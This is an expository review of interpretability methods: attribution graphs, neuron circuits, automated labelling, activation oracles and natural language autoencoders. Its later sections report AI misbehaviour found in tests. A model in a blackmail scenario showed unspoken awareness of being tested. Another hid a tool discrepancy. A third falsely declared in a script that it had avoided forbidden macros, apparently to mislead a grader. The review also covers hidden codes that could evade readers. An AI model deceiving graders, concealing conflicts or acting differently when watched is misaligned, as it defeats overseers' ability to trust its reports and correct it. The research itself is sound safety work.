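Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, including the finding that the model Haiku chooses rhymes before it writes a line of verse. Even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs leave out a large part of the computation, by the researchers' own measures. One representative graph from the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error terms, which nobody can interpret. A more lenient measure gives partial credit by looking at each important node's inputs separately, and for this graph 80% of those inputs came from features or words. Pruning loses more of the computation. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the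 lenient measure, while the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

The method fails altogether on some prompts. Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, but the graph traces this only to features at option B. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step works through attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, Haiku refused a request in scrambled capital letters for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

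The human work is the main obstacle to scaling. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic estimates a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words. Modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each of those words would need its own graph.

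The computing power is easier to obtain. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, takes about 210 hours for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. That is a steep increase, 18-fold for a model 4.5 times as big, although the larger run also uses more features and more text. Once a transcoder is trained, other people can reuse it for any prompt. In May 2025 Anthropic released software that draws these graphs for popular open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that trained a transcoder for a Llama model with 1 billion weights in 17 hours on eight H100s. The library's transcoders for that model and GPT-2 had replacement scores of about 0.8.

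### Is it the right model's circuit?

The most serious objection is that an attribution graph describes the substitute model rather than the original network. Training makes the transcoder match each layer's output, but it could compute that output differently from the original.

Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example of a cross-layer transcoder misrepresenting a model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, has a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that pass the signal along. Farther along, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into features in the first layer and no longer shows the reinforcement. If the original model works by reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents it. But this simplification is also the main reason to use cross-layer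 transcoders, which shortened the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Interventions on the original model address part of the objection. Across 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, which is good, but many individual influences could still be wrong.

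They also made the same changes to the original model and the corrected copy and compared the effects. One layer later, the two models had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and the copy became especially poor at predicting the size of an effect. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short step than for a long chain of steps.

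Some of the confirmations are also nearly automatic. With attention held fixed, suppressing the "Dallas" features almost has to weaken "Texas", because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the connection in the graph. The later effects, on "say Austin" and the final answer, are more informative, so the change to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the drop in "Texas".

The tests are also fairly easy to pass. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Such a test can show that a group of features pushes the answer in the expected direction, but not that the graph gives the right size for the effect or that no other route matters. In the Dallas example, there is strong evidence for a "Texas" step, but most of the graph's other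 connections are untested, and even a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of them.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to meet the objection is to trace circuits directly in the model's neurons, without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B in January 2026, using an attribution method called RelP. RelP scores a neuron by multiplying its activation, or the change in its activation between two matched prompts, by the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

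Ordinary gradients can be misleading here because the model has many nonlinear steps. RelP replaces each with a multiplication by a constant. For example, SiLU(x) equals x × σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. RelP fixes σ(x) at its value for the current input. Products need a separate correction. If a neuron computes a × b, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives ab both times, so the total is twice the neuron's output. RelP therefore halves each contribution.

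These changes affect only how the scores are calculated. The model runs as usual, so there are no error terms. RelP also needs only one backward pass through the model, whereas the integrated gradients that Arora and colleagues used as a comparison need ten. But RelP holds attention patterns fixed, so it has the same limitation that obscured how Haiku recognised 1945.

The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should score "does" higher than "do", although "managers" is closer to the verb. Arora and colleagues used four sentence types. They found each circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 new pairs. The measure m was the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb.

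To test a circuit, they set all the other neurons to their average activations, which removes information about the particular sentence. They then did the reverse and set only the circuit's neurons to their averages:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

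where "with nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose m is 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 with nothing, 4.1 with only the circuit and 0.7 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. The second measure catches backup mechanisms, since removing a circuit that has a backup changes little.

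With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures. Circuits of SAE features had been somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons when found with integrated gradients, but RelP closed that gap for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Much of the earlier preference for SAEs came from a poor choice of comparison. Other researchers had compared SAE features with the numbers an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, which mix all its neurons together, and circuits built from those numbers were about 100 times as large. The Llama comparison used a single published set of SAEs, so a better set might still do better, but results on two Gemma models agreed.

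A person could read 200 neuron descriptions in an afternoon, but there are far too many connections to read that quickly. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

They also repeated the Dallas example. They used RelP to find 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups much like those in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Finding similar steps in a different model, with different components, makes it much less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.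 The hand-picking is a weakness, though, because anyone who knows what the circuit should contain can probably find some of it among 257 neurons.

### Turning circuits into sentences

Several research teams have tried to automate the labelling and grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them into named groups. This cost between 5 and 60 cents per graph. A judge model then used a group's description to pick out the passages that activated the group's features. It was right 81.7% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups, 81.8% for groups made by people and 54.7% for random groups.

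The method found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. GPT-5 mini also saw the question, so it could have guessed that "Texas" belonged in the answer without using the graph. But Patel and colleagues checked the groups by intervening on them, and suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less likely. Their labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show how the model calculated.

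*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for neurons. Its software groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and promote the same answers. Language models then write and score a description of each group, much as they do for single neurons. On eight groups from the Texas circuit, predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the words that drove each group and 0.81 with its effects on the output. An expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it kept the best of 20 attempts.

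ADAG has also explained why Llama gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers to a prompt from a hurried user with five leftover pills. It found a group of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" and steered the model towards safety. Switching them off raised the rate to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers became incoherent. ADAG also found an influence that few people would have guessed from reading the prompt, a group of 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous", which the user had used to describe the model's earlier advice. Doubling their activations raised the rate to 90%.

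An explanation of a circuit can be wrong because it misdescribes the circuit or because the circuit misrepresents the model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) checks for the first error by comparing a language model's summary of a circuit graph with the graph's data. The circuit summaries passed every check on the example prompts, but they could still be wrong about the model if the graphs misrepresent it.

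Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, addresses the second link on a small scale. Mahale tested GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale copied activations between runs to find which attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) mattered for this task. Six heads accounted for 61.4% of the model's preference for the right name. Software then turned the findings into sentences, either by filling in a template or with a language model.

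Mahale scored the explanations with two measures adapted from research on highlighted words. Sufficiency is how much of the behaviour remains when only the cited heads are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much is lost when they are removed. Sufficiency was 100% and comprehensiveness was 22%. The six heads can do the task alone, but the model can do most of it without them because other heads serve as backups. In Arora and colleagues' terms, the circuit is faithful but far from complete. A reader told that "these heads produce the answer" would wrongly expect the model to fail without them.

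The language model's sentences scored 64% higher on quality than the template sentences. Better writing doesn't fix the missing backups, however, as long as the sentences describe the same six heads. Mahale also found no correlation (r = 0.009) between the model's confidence in an answer and the faithfulness of the explanation, so users can't treat a confident answer as a sign that its explanation is faithful.

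## Translating internal states into plain language

Researchers have to label neurons, features and circuits and piece them together before they explain anything. A newer approach trains a language model to take an activation as input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and describe it in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but a language model can write convincing sentences that are false, so the hard part is finding out whether they accurately describe the activation.

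### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target) that researchers have fine-tuned with LoRA. The user types a question, such as whether a text is positive, after one placeholder token for each activation. Following the oracle's second layer, software adds each activation v to the residual stream h at its placeholder:

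h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling makes v as long as h, so activations from different layers all arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target received, such as what tone it should take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion, which is much less compute than a large set of transcoders requires.

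One test used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That score is low, but the correct answers must have come at least partly from the activations, because the word appeared nowhere in the prompt and the oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

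In many other tests, the answers could have come from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) re-examined a benchmark used for a forerunner of these oracles, which includes questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the activations, and also 64% from the original text without the activations. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to recover the text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were about as good on most of the tasks. An oracle could therefore do well by working out the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

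To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues invented people and gave them favourite foods and sports. When only the target had learned these facts, the model reading its activations got none of them right. When only the reader had learned them, it still gave "correct" answers 12 to 45% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't have contained the facts. A few of those answers were lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten or so possible answers, but a faithful reader would not have produced the rest. The Taboo result is compatible with this, because "tree" and "gold" are words an oracle has already learned. It may be able to recognise familiar concepts in an activation while filling in everything else from its own training.

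It is also hard to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

### From activation to text and back

A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10% (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. Oracles also need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation.

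Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and outputs a vector.

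Training tries to make that vector, ĥ, match the original activation, h:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If the squared distance to h̄ is 0.50 on average and the squared distance to the reconstruction is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

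A fresh copy of the target has not been trained on activations in place of words, so it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

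The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and the descriptions that produce the vectors closest to the original activation get the highest rewards. The reconstructor also trains on these descriptions during this stage. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

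The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. A penalty on the verbalizer's reward helps prevent this. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, so the descriptions keep the style of Claude's summaries. They therefore look like explanations partly because the researchers trained the verbalizer to write that way.

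For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 580 GPU hours. Using an NLA is the more compute-intensive part. The verbalizer writes roughly 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens for a single layer. In practice, people read the descriptions at a few chosen positions.

### Editing the description to change the model

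Because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, researchers can edit a description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ends the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line. This agrees with an earlier finding from attribution graphs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

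The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and steered the model at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α is the steering strength. When α was 0.5 or more, the rabbit disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

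The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the model's internal state at the end of that line, and left the words about numbers alone. Steering with the resulting difference vector made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

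This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to make its choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the experiment does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

Neither experiment shows that the rest of the description was right. The reconstructor is itself a language model, and it may be able to make a useful steering vector from "penalty" and "reward" whatever else the text says. Making the same edit in a deliberately wrong description would test this. If that steered the model equally well, the success would be due to the reconstructor, not the verbalizer.

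### Why a model answered in Russian

The most practical result came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word was not the trigger.

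The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later switch to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

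In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

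In both cases the NLA supplied a hypothesis and another method confirmed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way.

### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which the words carry information that a human reader would miss. For example, they could encode information in the order of the passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. It fell much further when they cut the text to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those changes also remove information. They concluded that there was little evidence of hidden codes.

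These tests would catch a code based on exact wording, but probably not one based on false statements. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the text is about a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to read "mirror" as "lamp". A French translation would contain "miroir" in the same place, and the reconstructor could still recover that the text is about a lamp.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs of small models, using artificial stories and market scenes where every fact was known. Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor trained without the pair's descriptions. Changing one of the coded words affected the reconstruction 53 to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23% of the time with the new one. Both reconstructors could still use true statements. Nobody has shown that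 NLAs for large models contain such codes, but the translation test is not a good reason to rule them out.

### How much of the text is false

Many statements in NLA descriptions are false, and some are easy to catch because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in Opus 4.6's descriptions with the source texts. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of claims about a theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail. Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention.

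Claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers trust repeated themes more than single statements. This seems sensible, but the repetitions are not independent, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text. The same mistake could easily appear in several descriptions in a row.

The reconstructor provides only a weak automatic check on whether claims are true. Deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction, and on average it did less harm than deleting a true one. Deleting a false but related claim also did more harm on average than deleting an unrelated one. But the differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

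If true claims help more, reinforcement learning ought to make the descriptions more accurate. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In smaller open models it got worse. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and also found that false claims and writing errors increased as the FVE rose. They then measured the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

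| Target model | NLA released by Anthropic | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | not tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |

These figures may somewhat overstate the errors, because a correct statement about the model's plans can also lack support in the source. The rabbit in the couplet would count as unsupported, since the first line doesn't mention one. But many of the errors are invented details. One source text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave three different wrong names.

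Even so, a judge model given only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be mostly false and still give a reader, or a reconstructor, a good idea of the text.

Zhang and Turner tested how far this can go by corrupting the warm start. First they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without carrying any information about the activation. Then they had Claude write entirely false summaries. The NLA warm-started on these reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the normal NLA's 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text.

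One explanation is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. An NLA trained using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn to decode. In either case, a high FVE is almost no evidence that a given sentence is true.

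Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by changing specific claims one at a time in the descriptions from Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a clear difference to the reconstruction. The test is not very sensitive, since in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Allowing for that would raise the 2% to perhaps 8%. A simple probe also recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the general topic. Many of the details may no longer be in the activation, in which case the verbalizer has to omit or invent them, and it has learned to write detailed descriptions.

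The loss can also fail to reward correct information. Suppose activations point north, south, east or west equally often, and the verbalizer correctly writes "north or south". The reconstructor still has to choose one direction. If it chooses north, the squared distance is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the text, the same guess gives squared distances of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for north, south, east and west, which also average 2, so the correct text doesn't lower the loss.

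Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' version, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either north or east, the text "north or south" now earns a reward because it rules out east. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones and contained fewer false claims. However, the new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true, and 61 to 73% of the claims were still false or unsupported.

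### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Companies test models for dangerous behaviour before release, but the results mean little if a model behaves better because it can tell it is being tested. A model may write that it suspects a test, but it could also recognise one without writing so. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description of its internal state included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

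No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should make a model more or less likely to recognise a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to being tested in at least one description. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 descriptions.

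| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness on tests | 4% of real coding sessions flagged; more than 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 of 16 tests |
| Steer towards or away from awareness | More or less awareness | Moved in the expected direction on all six tests |
| Rewrite test questions to look like real requests | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences could be chance |

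On seven of the ten tests that exceeded the 5% mark, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing tests, so outright false alarms seem rare.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector they added. The rewritten questions avoid this problem, but a question that looks less like an exam could lead to fewer mentions of exams even if the model had no belief about being tested.

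The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the numbers only to compare tests or conditions, since a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is being tested.

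Asking an oracle is more direct. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks one whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then swaps the order of the two options in case the oracle tends to pick the last one. But the question itself introduces the idea of a test. An NLA is not prompted to mention tests, so it is more informative when its output does mention one.

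### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong way to check an explanation. They imagine a description with two claims. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second describes what the activation does, but the reconstruction might be equally good if that claim were deleted or replaced with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

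Šekrst and Geld make the same point with the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that needed only "Texas" would score them equally. They acknowledge that in a real NLA, the two phrases would produce slightly different vectors. But the score would then depend on which vector was closer to the original, and the truth of the sentence would matter only if it happened to move the vector closer.

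The evidence on false claims supports them. An NLA trained to write falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. That experiment and the deletion tests on Claude checked only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is doing are much harder to check, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

The reward experiment is the best evidence against the argument. "Even numbers are rewarded" describes how the model represents its situation, and changing the reward to a penalty changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit moved the vector to a different region, and that the model's response shows only that the region affects its choice. The state might be a belief about rewards, a copy of the instruction or a tendency towards certain answers, and all of these could respond to steering in the same way. They also point out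 that the evidence came from steering the model and watching its answers, not from the reconstruction score.

This reply is partly convincing. The experiment does test more than identification, because the direction of the change could be predicted from the edit, whereas a claim about the reader's social class would have given no basis for predicting anything about odd and even numbers. It may not matter for many practical purposes whether the state counts as a belief. But Šekrst and Geld are right that the check came from the intervention, and most NLA descriptions are never tested this way.

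They make a similar objection to the work on test awareness. A state that tracked artificial wording or exam format would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested. This response shows that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the verbalizer has described it correctly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They write that nothing in the training objective requires a description to have any connection to the activation's meaning, and that the verbalizer could infer things the activation does not contain. They don't treat a good reconstruction as proof, and they backed up each case study with another method. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these precautions but worry that they are least available where they matter most. Researchers could confirm the cause of the Russian replies by searching the training data, but there is no comparable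 record of whether a model is hiding a goal.

One of Anthropic's own examples shows the difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model hadn't written that. This interpretation is plausible, but a person could also have reached it by reading the script.

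Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA output should list what a state responds to separately from what it supposedly does, and mark the second as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Users should also see how often the NLA's checkable claims are false. To test a claim, they suggest the method from the couplet, in which a tester edits the claim and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the claim. If it does, the tester can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would take fairly little effort for a single claim, but a description of one token contains several.

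### Does the text reveal more than the prompt?

Even a true description is of limited use if a person could learn the same thing from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation, but they expect a language model with the full prompt would also do well on all the tests used to measure this.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked it whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

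The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association that the model had memorised, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information about as often. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's text included the cause only 0.6% of the time. Šekrst and Geld worry that nobody checks the claims in NLA descriptions about the role of a state, but for ordinary behaviour the descriptions seldom include such claims.

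Karvonen and colleagues also revisited four of Anthropic's case studies, including the Russian replies. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus without giving the cause, and in every case it could guess the cause that the NLA had suggested. This weakens the claim that the researchers needed an NLA to think of faulty translations. But a good guess is easier to recognise once the answer is known, and people investigating a new fault would not know which of several guesses to pursue.

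The test with edited prompts also favours the prompt, because all the causes were in it. Activations have more to add when a model has learned something that its prompt doesn't contain. The Taboo models are one example, and NLAs have helped AI agents uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In such cases, a concept that appears in the description but not in the conversation is a clue even if the description doesn't explain how the concept affects the answer.

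In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that NLAs can describe a vector that no prompt produced. They combined activations as in a word analogy, where "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" should give something like "Rome". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely the subtracted one. They also found that an NLA can be reused without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, and that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. An auditor could therefore train one NLA on a base model and use it to look for changes made by later fine-tuning.

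## Whether readers can predict a model from its explanations

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs and similar tools help a reader predict a model's behaviour, but the reader was another language model. People such as doctors, judges and safety auditors may learn more or less from an explanation than a language model does.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels:

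- In an application-grounded test, real users do a real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and the tester counts how many of the model's errors they catch.
- In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. They need no special expertise, so the tester can recruit more of them for less money.
- A functionally-grounded test has no human readers. Researchers compute a score that they assume reflects the quality of the explanation, such as how few parts it has.

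Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the last kind most appropriate after studies with people have shown that the type of explanation is understandable. Research on neurons, sparse autoencoders and NLAs has mostly skipped those studies. For instance, having a language model simulate a neuron from its label involves no people.

### A test with a control group

Suppose a bank wants to know whether explanations help its staff predict a model that approves or rejects loans. Sixty people study the same ten applications and the model's decisions on them. Thirty of these people also see an explanation of each decision, and the other thirty are the control group. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on 20 new applications. If the control group gets 70% right and the other group gets 85% right, then

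gain = 85% − 70% = 15 percentage points

normalised gain = (85% − 70%) / (100% − 70%) = 0.5

The normalised gain means that the explanations eliminated half of the errors people would otherwise have made.

Without the control group, the bank would know only the 85% figure, most of which has nothing to do with the explanations. If the model approves 70% of applications, a person who always guesses "approve" will be right 70% of the time. People can also do well by working out the correct decision themselves, since a good model usually makes it. To prevent both, the tester can choose applications so that the model approves half of them and is wrong on half of them.

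The number of people matters too. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the gain is about 5 points. With five in each group it is about 11, so the tester could easily miss a gain of 10 points. (Real margins are somewhat wider, because one person's predictions tend to resemble each other.)

In forward simulation, the reader sees an input, such as a loan application, along with an explanation, and predicts the model's decision. In counterfactual simulation, the reader is also shown the decision, and then predicts what the model would decide on an edited version of the application, for example one in which the applicant earns more. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally suggested asking people what they would have to change to get a different decision, but predictions are easier to collect and score.

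### Five kinds of explanation, 32 students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test on two small neural networks. One judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The readers were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second session, so there were 39 tests and 2,166 predictions in all. Each student made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so there was no separate control group. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that guessing the correct answer would not help students predict the network's answer.

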